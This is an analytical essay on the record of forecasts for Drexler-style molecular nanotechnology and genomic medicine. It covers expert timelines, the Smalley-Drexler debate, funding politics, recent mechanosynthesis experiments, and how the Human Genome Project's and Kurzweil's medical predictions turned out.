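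Even a correct calculation of how a machine would work doesn't show how to build it. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that the word "assembler" only named something that nobody knew how to do. Drexler's answer was to plan backwards. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) quotes his 1992 account, in which researchers start with the goal, look for tools that could build it, then for tools that could build those, until they reach something a laboratory can already make. Merkle compared the intermediate tools to base camps on a mountain, and he and Freitas warned readers not to mistake a glimpse of the summit for being close to it. The method can produce a good plan, but planners who have not filled in every step don't know how many there are.

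The method also doesn't give a date. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for a rocket's speed in 1903, but the first satellite flew only in 1957, after governments had spent heavily on missiles. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepted many of Drexler's conclusions about what physics allows, but pointed out that technology could keep growing at its present rate for a few more centuries before reaching those limits. He guessed that people had come 10 to 30% of the way in the 27 years since Drexler's first book, which implies 90 to 270 years in total at that pace.

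Drexler understood this limit as well as his critics did. When Eisenhart asked him for a time frame, he replied that it was much easier to calculate a molecule's behaviour than to estimate what "a world full of researchers" would do over a span of years, but he still gave a date, as he usually did at the time.

### Dates for the first assembler

*Wired* asked five experts in August 1995 when the first molecular assembler would appear, in a poll by David Pescovitz, one of its contributing editors. They answered:

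| Expert | Field | First assembler |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Smalley | Chemistry | 2000 |
| Robert Birge | Chemistry | 2005 |
| J. Storrs Hall | Computer science | 2010 |
| Eric Drexler | Molecular nanotechnology | 2015 |
| Donald Brenner | Materials science | 2025 |
| **Average** | | **2011** |

The five forecasts behind the average spanned 25 years. Drexler, who had more reason than anyone to be hopeful, gave a later date than three of the other four. Smalley gave the earliest, though he later became the leading sceptic and argued in 2001 that assemblers were physically impossible. In 1995 he may have been picturing something simpler than Drexler's machine, since chemists could already make molecules that assemble themselves. If so, the average combined forecasts of different things. All five dates have now passed without an assembler.

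Drexler's own estimates varied. In October 1987, according to COMPUTE!'s *Editor's Notes* (1987), he expected the breakthrough in 20 years, "give or take a decade or two", a range of 1987 to 2027. In 1992 he told Eisenhart 15 years, and told Gore's subcommittee that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major applications. A year later he told *Wired* to expect remarkable results around 2015, in a forecast collected by Elon University. The 2003 talk described by Idle Words put universal assemblers within perhaps the next 50 years.

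The people around Drexler mostly expected the assembler between 2010 and 2030. *Wired* reported in 1993 that Merkle thought it might take 20 years. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that one to two decades was plausible and that most estimates ranged from one to four. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected full molecular nanotechnology around 2025. In his endorsement of Drexler's anniversary edition, he said that the roadmap was now clear "over the next couple of decades".

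The most urgent forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was about 20 in 1999 and later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. He guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought that deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay in a continuing dispute over his record, reprints the passage. In a separate passage in *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and an AI that could improve itself beyond human level in 2020. He wanted to speed up the AI so that it would arrive first, and this was a large part of his reason for working on it.

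| Forecaster | Made in | Expected | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, in COMPUTE! | 1987 | About 2007, give or take 10 to 20 years | A breakthrough in molecular engineering and AI |
| Drexler, in Eisenhart | 1992 | About 2007 | Adding up the steps |
| Drexler, in Elon University's collection | 1993 | Around 2015 | The trend in miniaturisation |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | By 2010 | Recent laboratory news |
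| Freitas and Merkle | 2004 | 2014 to 2024 | Judgement, assuming that a design comes first |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Around 2025 | Trends in technology |

### How the forecasters reached their dates

Drexler's 1992 estimate was the most careful, because he described the steps required. He thought researchers could build a crude molecular manipulator in a few months by fixing a protein to the tip that an atomic force microscope moves across a surface. Turning this into a capable tool might take five years. The tool could then build devices with about 100 moving parts, which could build more devices like themselves and, after several years of development, make products in visible quantities. Another five years might bring a very wide range of products. Drexler said the steps added up to 15 years but that he "wouldn't place any great confidence on that number".

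Adding up steps in this way gives a date when everything could be finished if nothing went wrong. If each of three stages had a 70% chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, the chance that all three would do so would be about 34%. Drexler's sum also assumed that experiments would take about a day each and that budgets would be large in the later years, though the field had little money in the United States at the time.

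His 1993 forecast assumed that devices would keep shrinking as they had for decades, reaching the size of molecules around 2015. But he had told Eisenhart the year before that shrinking microchips was a "top-down path", in which large machines carve ever smaller features, and that he did not think it led to molecular manufacturing. An assembler has to work from the bottom up, joining small molecules into larger structures. Bruns's reliance on chip makers had the same weakness, and so does Kurzweil's forecast to the extent that it depends on technology continuing to shrink.

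Yudkowsky knew of a similar graph of the smallest amount of material that people could manipulate, which reached the atomic scale around 2035. He dismissed that date because IBM had already spelled its name in single xenon atoms, which he took to mean that nanotechnology was ahead of schedule. A more natural conclusion is that the graph measured the wrong thing. By its standard, people had reached the end of the trend in 1990, but nine years later they still had no working part of an assembler, so the ability to manipulate single atoms had not been the bottleneck.

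He replaced the graph with news from laboratories. Machines could produce any sequence of DNA, and cells could turn the DNA into proteins. Atomic force probes had recently formed chemical bonds. Physicists had made "artificial atoms", tiny structures that hold electrons much as an atom does, and he took these as the surest sign that nanotechnology was "just around the corner". Each item was true, but news reports are a biased sample, since laboratories rarely announce that they failed to take the next step. Joy had changed his mind on the same kind of evidence, a colleague's report on molecular electronics.

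Yudkowsky also wrote that if a time machine could send back 100K of data describing the right protein, people would have nanotechnology overnight. He meant to show how close it was, but the example equally shows that laboratories could make the protein and didn't know which one to make. Knowing that the equipment is ready doesn't let anyone predict when an unknown design will be found.

Many of these dates rested on the belief that one breakthrough would deliver everything else. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, predicted that virtually everything Drexler had ever written about would arrive within a year of the first assembler. Drexler seems to have believed something similar. *A Double Feature on The Extropians* describes how, in 1995, he and six other Extropians, including the computer scientist Nick Szabo, gave dates for a list of future technologies.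 According to a comment on *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler expected complete assemblers, the revival of people frozen after death and the copying of minds into computers by 2026, and a later review ranked his forecasts last of the seven.

A forecaster who expects everything to follow from one event has little to check along the way. If assemblers would bring cures, cheap goods and space travel within a year, the absence of those things doesn't show whether the assembler is one year away or a hundred. In January 1999 Yudkowsky had called nanotechnology a "wild card" that might enter the game at any time or never, which fits this uncertainty much better than a deadline of 2010. Drexler's plan was easier to test because he expected each step to pay for the next, beginning with better microscopes and a device that could read DNA one molecule at a time.

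Drexler's supporters later emphasized funding more. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 4* suggested that a major, well-funded effort to try many routes at once might produce some limited laboratory prototypes in a decade. The writer did not expect such an effort and considered 2030 or even 2040 a better estimate.

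## Why molecular nanotechnology did not arrive

Nobody has built an assembler, and nearly all the dates Drexler and his supporters gave for one have passed. People who followed the field offer three explanations. Some chemists think the machine is impossible. Drexler and several of his allies blame the US government's nanotechnology programme, which took over the word "nanotechnology" and spent its money on other research. Others, including some physicists who found the idea exciting, think Drexler's circle underestimated how much basic science was needed and had no useful products to sell along the way.

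All of these could be partly true, but they imply different outcomes when someone finally pays for the experiments. Since December 2025, a company in Ottawa has been publishing results that make it possible to check them.

### Smalley's chemical objection

Richard Smalley of Rice University shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the discovery of fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. He later wrote that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work in nanotechnology. By 2001 he was Drexler's best-known critic. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published that year in Scientific American, he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear, and the subtitle reads, "The simple answer is never".

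Smalley reasoned that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the reaction site, so an assembler would have to control many atoms at once, each with its own arm. Because the arms would also be made of atoms, they could not be made small enough to all fit around a site about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the arm carrying it and not come off. He considered both problems fundamental.

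Drexler, Merkle, Freitas, Hall and others replied the same year. They wrote that many reactions involve only two partners, so a machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. They accepted that some tools would stick, but not that all of them would. Their best evidence was the ribosome, which could not work if fat and sticky fingers ruled out all such machines.

*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters in which the two men argued directly. Drexler complained that Smalley had invented the fingers. He said he had always proposed positioning reactive molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds to neighbouring atoms. Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes work only in water and that biology cannot produce "a crystal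 of silicon, or steel, or copper, or aluminum". He argued that an assembler working without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as a solvent and random motion do in a flask, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules apart until they were needed. He expected each device to carry out about a million steps a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose something else to build. Smalley replied that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, and that pushing two molecules together would usually cause an unwanted one.

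Smalley was wrong that enzymes work only in water. As the Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* explains, chemists had known since 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents without water, and a few can act on vapours with no liquid. This removed his stated reason for limiting assemblers to the materials of living things, but it didn't give Drexler a working reaction, because an enzyme in a dry solvent still can't build a silicon crystal. Smalley also doubted how often the particular reactions on the short list would go right, and Drexler could answer that doubt only with calculations.

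By then Congress had asked for a review, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found Drexler's ideas hard to evaluate because experiments had not yet demonstrated many of the key concepts. It reported no specific error in his calculations. It placed Drexler's ideas in a tradition of visionary engineering, alongside Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets and recent studies of space elevators, and said that his ideas did not yet amount to a research plan. The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect the theory to the long-term goal.

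The question was still open in 2015, when Open Philanthropy published *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*. The foundation had consulted five people who knew the field, including Drexler and two sceptical physicists. They generally thought that some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, and none of them suggested that Smalley's exchange with Drexler had settled the matter.

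### How the money went elsewhere

According to the National Research Council, Clinton's National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) coordinates what federal agencies want to study. It gives out no grants itself. It officially defines nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter between roughly 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can behave in unusual ways. A chemist making catalysts, an engineer shrinking transistors and a pharmacologist designing drug particles could all qualify without changing subject. Work on an assembler could qualify too, but hardly any laboratories were trying to build one.

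Federal spending on nanotechnology reached $961 million in 2004, more than three times the 2000 level. Lane and Kalil (2005), who had both helped start the National Nanotechnology Initiative in Clinton's White House, complained that the government's commitment had since flattened, putting American leadership at risk.

Drexler argued in *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004) that the broad definition let specialists from many fields attach the glamour of Feynman's idea to unrelated research. He said the resulting "funding coalition" misunderstood the original goal, distrusted its promise and feared public alarm about its dangers. On the website Edge, he called the short-term work "well worth doing", but not if it meant neglecting the machines that the long-term promise depended on.

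Bill Joy's essay had brought the dangers of self-copying machines to public attention in April 2000, just as the National Nanotechnology Initiative was starting. According to Baum, Smalley, who had long campaigned for a national programme, believed that speculation about such dangers threatened public support for the whole field. But Drexler's idea of molecular manufacturing was still helping to win votes. The New Atlantis reported that lawmakers who talked about the industrial potential of nanotechnology had his idea in mind, rather than products such as stain-resistant trousers. The same article says that the 2003 nanotechnology bill at first called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", but this was changed to "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to guide them. As a result, the National Research Council's committee devoted only a few pages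 to assemblers.

J. Storrs Hall, the computer scientist who had told *Wired* to expect an assembler in 2010, gives a harsher account in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, retold in Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring*. Hall says that public enthusiasm brought in government money, which researchers then competed for, and that materials scientists adopted the name "nanotechnology" and found it easier to discredit the original research than to outdo it.

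Not everyone on Drexler's side went so far. The Foresight Institute's *The nanotechnology we were promised* insists that the initiative's basic science deserved every cent of its funding, but complains that borrowing the name "nanotechnology" caused confusion and raised false hopes.

The figures support the claim of neglect. The Foresight Institute counted about two dozen presentations at the initiative's 2003 conference, none of them about molecular nanotechnology, and put direct federal funding for it at "nil". Private funding didn't make up for this. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and that the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related research group, took in $2,194. The federal nanotechnology budget for 2015 was more than $1.5 billion, over 1,800 times Foresight's revenue. Nine years after the National Research Council recommended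 experiments, there was still no focused effort to build atomically precise factories. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* likewise describes relatively little investment in the technology.

Because of this neglect, no one gave Drexler's plan a fair test, but that doesn't show it would have passed. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a Lack of Government Funding Holding Back Molecular Nanotechnology?* accepted that the back-room politics might be real but doubted that a lack of money explained the missing experiments. The physicist Richard Jones, a sceptic whom Open Philanthropy consulted, rejects the political explanation in *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog, Soft Machines. He writes that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a good way to make a scientific career, so Smalley's disapproval should have attracted challengers. American quarrels also wouldn't have stopped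 researchers abroad, and Jones asks why no one in China has built molecular nanotechnology if it is easy.

His question counts against the claim that molecular nanotechnology was easy to develop. It is weaker evidence against the claim that it was hard but possible with a large budget, because other countries may have copied the American idea of what nanotechnology was. Jones told Open Philanthropy that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. That amount is about 1% of what the NNI was spending over such a period.

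### What the money bought

Science managers who supported the government programme also had large hopes. They forecast a world market for nanotechnology goods of $1 trillion a year by 2015, with some two million people working in it. Tim Harper founded Cientifica, a consultancy that sold nanotechnology forecasts to investors and governments. His *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?* explains that such totals could combine semiconductor devices, sunscreens, polishing slurries, drug-delivery systems, catalysts, laboratory instruments and textile finishes. Cientifica itself had warned in a 2003 report that the phrase "nanotechnology market" was close to meaningless if it covered all of these.

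The method of counting mattered as much as the list. Suppose a $30,000 car has a nanoparticle coating worth $50. A million such cars add $50 million to the market if a forecaster counts only the coating, and $30 billion if they count the whole car. Forecasts near a trillion dollars generally counted whole products.

Chips are the most important example. By 2006, according to the National Research Council, the newest factories were making circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide, just within the official definition of nanotechnology. Chip makers had reached that width by following Moore's law, and would have done so without a nanotechnology programme. An industry with sales of hundreds of billions of dollars a year could therefore count as part of the nanotechnology market without changing direction. Whether the forecast came true by 2015 depends on whose count is used, and even if it did, that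 would be little evidence of what the programme achieved.

Nanoscale materials science did produce valuable things. Jones's main example is the particles that carry genetic instructions into cells in Moderna's and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccines. The particles grew out of years of research on delivering cancer drugs, and hundreds of millions of people have received the vaccines. Other results are less visible. Harper co-founded NanoSight, whose instruments let laboratories see and measure nanoparticles in a liquid, and he reports that an international committee has published 118 technical standards for the field. He thinks existing industries absorbed the useful parts of nanotechnology and dropped the label. The US government still funds the initiative, whose total since 2001 comes to nearly $47 billion, including the $1.45 billion requested for 2026.

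None of this came from assemblers. The vaccine particles form by themselves when their ingredients mix in a liquid, without any machine placing molecules in chosen positions. As Jones says, they work by analogy with cell biology.

### The missing steps

Jones thinks that Drexler and his followers worked mainly in theory and underestimated the practical difficulties. In 2005 he listed six practical problems that stood in the way, and he thinks there has been little progress on them since. He also thinks they drew the wrong lesson from biology. Drexler started from the ribosome but designed gears and bearings like those in a factory. Inside a cell, heat constantly jostles everything, surfaces stick together, and drag from water is so strong at that scale that momentum hardly matters. Cells make use of these conditions. Their parts drift until they meet the right partner, and their proteins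 work by changing shape.

Two methods that follow biology more closely have at least reached the laboratory. Ben Feringa won a share of the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his molecular motors, and Ned Seeman founded a field in which strands of DNA assemble themselves into designed shapes. Jones notes that neither method looks much like mechanical engineering.

Drexler has an answer to part of this, since the physics of a warm, wet cell doesn't apply inside his sealed, dry machines. But his plan starts with protein machines working in liquid. Jones told Open Philanthropy that it was completely unclear how anyone would get from those to dry machines, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds. Jones's argument is therefore stronger against Drexler's plan for building such machines than against the machines themselves.

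The route also offered few chances to make money. In the chip industry, sales from each generation of factories help finance the next. The National Research Council calculated that if chip features kept halving in size every five years, factories would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years, around 2046. It added that the pace depended on economic incentives, which might disappear as the silicon transistor reached its limits. Drexler had hoped that sales of early products would finance his plan in the same way. Companies now sell one of the products he proposed, the single-molecule DNA reader, but they have used the income to improve DNA sequencing, which has not brought assemblers any closer.

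Some of Drexler's sympathisers have reached a similar view of private investors. A venture fund would have had to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years for a return, and even then a competitor might have made most of the profit, because one of the first uses of an assembler would be to make better ones. Microsoft and Apple similarly profited from operating systems after IBM and Bell Labs had done the early work. Governments were the remaining potential funders. *Engines of Creation* assumed that at least one of them could still run something like the Manhattan Project, but by 2000 that was doubtful even in the United States.

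This makes the political explanation look less like a plot. Agencies had to show results every few years, and materials research could supply them, while an assembler project could have offered mostly failed reactions and better calculations. According to an article in The New Atlantis, researchers who tried chemistry with scanning tunnelling microscopes found it "more technically difficult and less useful" than expected.

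### Atom-by-atom construction in 2025 and 2026

That judgement now needs revising, at least on the difficulty. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has shown that it can use mechanical pressure to break and form strong chemical bonds at chosen spots, without heat, light or an electric current. Drexler and his colleagues call this mechanosynthesis. Freitas and Merkle, Drexler's long-standing allies, are among the company's researchers.

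An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope is poorly suited to such work because its operator seldom knows how the atoms at the end of the metal tip are arranged. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement. Its moving part carries a flat silicon crystal, and tall molecules stand on the surface below. Each molecule acts as a tip that can image the silicon above and react with it. When one molecule is used up, the operator moves the crystal over another and continues at the same spot on the silicon.

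The molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms and one germanium atom, three legs that grip the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms on top under an iodine cap. In the first experiment, the researchers removed the cap, which left a highly reactive end, and lined it up with a single hydrogen atom on the crystal. They set the voltage to zero and brought the two surfaces together in steps of a fraction of an atom's width. When the surfaces were far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts held the hydrogen in place. The barrier shrank to nothing as the gap closed, and the hydrogen moved to the carbon, which binds it more strongly than the crystal does. This worked in 27 of 28 attempts.

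Adding atoms came next. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) stripped two neighbouring hydrogen atoms from the crystal to make a reactive site, then pressed the molecule's carbon pair, which was bonded to germanium, against it. When they pulled back, the germanium bond broke and the pair stayed on the silicon. They repeated this to draw an X from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added a second pair on top of a first, making a previously unreported chain of four carbon atoms.

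Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same molecule on bare silicon and got much less predictable results. When they pulled back, the carbon pair stayed on the silicon 54% of the time. In many other cases the molecule tore a silicon atom out of the crystal. They could rarely plan more than about five steps in a row. They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The modified molecule removed a silicon atom every time they used it.

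| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Complete a second four-carbon chain beside the first | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

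The experiments partly support both sides of the 2003 argument. Smalley predicted that pushing molecules together would often cause the wrong reaction, and on bare silicon it did. Drexler predicted that designers could fix this by changing the conditions, and the redesigned tool is a clear example. The reactions worked in a vacuum, and the carbon let go of its tool, so neither the need for a solvent nor "sticky fingers" is a general barrier. But few reactions are reliable so far, and nearly all the work took place at 4 kelvin, or 4 degrees above absolute zero. Only the removal of silicon also worked at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

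The distance to a factory is easiest to see from the arithmetic of errors. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is:

P = pⁿ

If each step works 93% of the time, ten steps in a row succeed about 48% of the time, and 100 steps less than 0.1% of the time. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 98%, at which 100 steps in a row would succeed only 13% of the time. For half the copies of a 1,000-step part to come out perfect, each step would have to work 99.93% of the time. Correcting mistakes along the way would relax this requirement, and Blue and colleagues have made a start by picking up stray silicon atoms. Speed is also a problem, because Drexler's design called for more than a million operations a second from each device, whereas the Ottawa researchers stop to take an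 image after each small approach.

The funding for these results gives some support to both sides of the dispute. Cowie and colleagues name a Canadian government innovation fund and the Canadian Bank Note Company as their backers, and the 2025 paper has 60 authors. Drexler's supporters could never have paid for work on anything like that scale themselves. The money brought real progress, as one would expect if the political explanation were right. But placing 18 carbon atoms in a pattern took a team of that size, as Jones would have expected.

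### A result that would decide

The most informative result would be a molecular tool that researchers build by mechanosynthesis and then use to build something else. Drexler's plan depends on tools that make better tools, and nobody has yet used one molecular tool to make another. Chemists make today's tools by ordinary synthesis, each tool works once, and a full-sized microscope has to move everything. The new tool would have to be a three-dimensional object of at least several dozen atoms, and building it would take a much larger set of reliable reactions than anyone has now.

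If the Ottawa group or a rival did this within a few years on roughly the present budget, the political explanation would become much stronger, because federal agencies could have funded a similar team from the start, though with poorer microscopes and slower computers. If the funding continued for a decade and the only reliable reactions were still a few operations on cold, flat silicon, Smalley would be right in practice, even if physics allows more in principle.

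A third possible outcome is that the reactions keep improving but no one builds an assembler because other products are more profitable. Cowie and colleagues suggest quantum devices and molecular electronics as uses for their method. If each step came to work 99.9% of the time and the company still chose to make those products, the chemistry would no longer be the obstacle, and the lack of a profitable route to the assembler would be the best remaining explanation.

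## The case for biotechnology and what followed

Biotechnology's supporters had products on sale, while supporters of Drexler's nanotechnology never did. Francis Collins, who led the public project to read the human genome, told the Massachusetts Medical Society in May 1999 that more than 50 gene-based drugs had reached American patients since regulators approved engineered insulin in 1982 (Collins, 1999, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*). Doctors were using them against cancer, heart attacks, strokes and diabetes.

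His project was running ahead of its timetable. Its planners had allowed 15 years and about $3 billion, and when work began in 1990 no laboratory had tools that could finish the job. The tools improved so quickly that in 1998 the project's leaders moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003, and they finished in April 2003. GenBank, the public database of DNA sequences, had taken 16 years to collect its first billion letters and only 15 months to collect its second. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled critics who had calculated from its early pace that the project would take thousands of years.

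Collins could also show how studying genes had helped explain disease. Researchers studying families with early Parkinson's disease had traced the cause to a stretch of chromosome 4 that contained about 100 genes. Scientists already knew that one of those genes made alpha-synuclein, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Within a few months, the researchers had shown that a mutation in this gene caused Parkinson's in those families. The same protein is also found in the damaged brain cells of nearly all Parkinson's patients, so the rare inherited form had given scientists a clue to the common one.

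Scientists had used their knowledge of a genetic fault to develop a drug for one cancer. In chronic myelogenous leukaemia, pieces of two chromosomes join and produce an abnormal protein that drives the disease. Chemists designed Gleevec to block this protein, and American regulators approved it in May 2001. In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian cited the drug's early trials as a model for what was coming. They reported that most drug companies expected genomics, the study of whole genomes, to supply the majority of their future drugs.

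### Opponents who agreed with the enthusiasts

Some of the strongest claims for biotechnology came from people who feared it. The activist Jeremy Rifkin argued in *The Biotech Century* (1998) that genes would become the raw material of a new economy, as metals and fossil fuels had been for the industrial one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama warned in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that biotechnology could change human nature, and wanted governments to regulate it. He expected mood-altering drugs and life-extending treatments to arrive well before genetically engineered children.

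Neither of them gave a date for the central claim. Their agreement with Collins is also weaker evidence than it looks, because critics and enthusiasts learned what was possible from the same scientists.

In his 2007 essay *Our Biotech Future*, the physicist Freeman Dyson predicted that biotechnology would dominate people's lives over the next 50 years as much as computers had over the previous 50. He imagined gardeners breeding new roses with home kits and children playing games with real eggs and seeds. His forecast runs until 2057. Since 2024, Americans have been able to buy a petunia that glows in the dark, but they can't yet design one at home.

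### Medicine in 2010 and 2020

Collins illustrated his forecast for 2010 with an imaginary patient. John is 23, smokes a pack of cigarettes a day and has high cholesterol, and his father died at 48. A single cheek swab is enough for 15 genetic tests, and he gets the results in a week. His lifetime risk of coronary artery disease is 70%, or 2.5 times the average. His risk is four times the average for colon cancer and six times for lung cancer. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring his heart risk down to normal, and he gives up smoking because the lung cancer result frightens him.

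Collins marked two of the Alzheimer's genes and one of the colon cancer genes in John's results as hypothetical, because nobody had found them. He also described a real test that should have made him more cautious. Hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron, affects about one in 300 people of northern European descent. A single mutation causes most cases, and doctors can treat it by regularly drawing blood, so it looked ideal for genetic screening. But some people with the mutation suffer severe organ damage and others never have a symptom, so doctors couldn't use the test to predict what would happen to a patient. Prediction was likely to be much harder for heart disease, in which many genes each have a small effect alongside diet and smoking.

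The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, part of the US government's public health agency, objected at the time that Collins was assuming the necessary data would exist by 2010, even though there was little investment in the studies that could supply them. Sequencing machines couldn't supply the data, because the studies had to follow large numbers of people until some fell ill.

The forecasts for 2020 came two years after the lecture. Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, told doctors that genetic prediction of disease and of drug response would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". The version they wrote with Jegalian for general readers gives the dates, and most of the forecasts are specific enough to score:

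| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First genes for some of the most common illnesses | 2006 to 2008 | Met |
| Predictive tests for many common conditions, with ways to reduce the risk | 2010 | Companies sold such tests, but they told most people little |
| Tests of drug response standard for many drugs | 2020 | Standard for some cancer drugs, uncommon elsewhere |
| New gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure, mental illness and many other conditions | 2020 | Largely missed |
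| A genetic profile of every tumour, with treatment matched to it | 2020 | Routine for some cancers, though only a minority of patients get a matching drug |

Collins's forecasts were most accurate on the tasks closest to sequencing and least accurate on those closest to the patient. In an interview with Big Think after the tenth anniversary of the draft genome, he admitted that most people had probably seen no obvious change in their medical care. He also said that nobody who understood the process could have promised to overturn medicine in a year or two, and he hoped he had never done so. He had not, and in 1999 he had warned that new treatments would generally need many more years of research. But he had set John's appointment in 2010, so it was reasonable to ask that year why the tests had not arrived.

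Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, judged that the 1999 forecasts had failed. They were right about the kind of care John would have received. But they wrote a year before the second set of forecasts was due, and treatment for some cancers had already changed a good deal.

### A year of life every year

In 2001 Kurzweil made the bolder forecast that within ten years genomics, custom-designed drugs and cloned organs would raise life expectancy by more than a year every year. He wrote that it had risen by a few days a year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks a year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by "almost a half a year every year". He advised readers to look after themselves "the old fashioned way" for a little longer, so that they would live to see the singularity.

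He gave no source for the current rate, and it was far too high. American life expectancy at birth rose from 75.4 years in 1990 to 76.8 in 2000, according to official statistics, or about seven weeks a year. Even the leading countries were gaining only about half as much as he said. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel calculated in 2002 that the highest national life expectancy in the world had risen by about three months a year since 1840.

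Oeppen and Vaupel's finding also undermines Kurzweil's forecast of exponential gains in life expectancy. He criticized other forecasters mainly for assuming steady progress when technology grows exponentially, but life expectancy in the leading countries had risen in a nearly straight line for 160 years, through the arrival of vaccines, antibiotics and heart surgery.

Gains in life expectancy are hard to accelerate once most children survive. Preventing the death of a one-year-old who then lives to 75 adds 74 years of life, while preventing a fatal heart attack at 75 adds perhaps 12. Doctors therefore have to save about six 75-year-olds to raise the average as much as saving one infant did.

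American life expectancy was 78.7 years in 2010 and 79.0 in 2024, after a steep fall and recovery during the Covid-19 pandemic. If it had risen by a year every year from 2011, it would have passed 91 by 2024.

### Cheap sequencing and expensive drugs

Kurzweil based his expectations for medicine on a real trend. He argued in Scientific American that biology was becoming an information technology, so its performance for a given price would double in less than a year. At that rate, it would be a thousand times as capable within a decade and a billion times as capable within 25 years. He cited the price of reading one letter of DNA, which had dropped from $10 in 1990 to under a penny.

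The price of sequencing then fell faster than almost anyone had predicted. According to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*, a human genome cost about $95 million to sequence in 2001, $525 in 2022 and $200 in 2023. From 2001 to 2022, the cost halved about every 14 months. NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, compares its cost figures with Moore's law. If the cost had halved every two years, as that law implies, a genome would still have cost about $66,000 in 2022.

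Drug development, by contrast, became less productive. In 2012 the analyst Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, a backwards spelling of the "Moore" in Moore's law. Scannell calculates in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years.

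| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sequencing a human genome | 2001 to 2022 | Down about 180,000-fold |
| The same cost, had it followed Moore's law | 2001 to 2022 | Down about 1,400-fold |
| New drugs per billion research dollars, after inflation | 1950 to 2010 | Down about 100-fold |

Genomics can't have caused a decline that began in 1950, but it didn't reverse the decline either. One reason is that sequencing is now such a small part of the cost of developing a drug that even making it free would save almost nothing. Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a review of the consultancy's yearly studies of large drug companies, puts the average cost of bringing a drug to market at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $1.19 billion in 2010. Sequencing the genomes of 1,000 patients during development would have cost $95 billion in 2001, which no company could have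 paid. At $525 each, it costs $525,000, or 0.02% of the 2025 average.

Most of the money goes on drugs that fail. Companies test a new drug for safety in a small group of people (Phase I), then for signs that it works in patients (Phase II), then in a much larger trial (Phase III). *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of research on drug testing, reports that only about 10% of drugs entering Phase I are approved, and that failures account for about 75% of the cost of each approved drug. If that share holds for Deloitte's figure, failures cost about $2 billion per approved drug. Doubling the success rate to 20% would cut failures per approved drug from nine to four and save about $1.1 billion.

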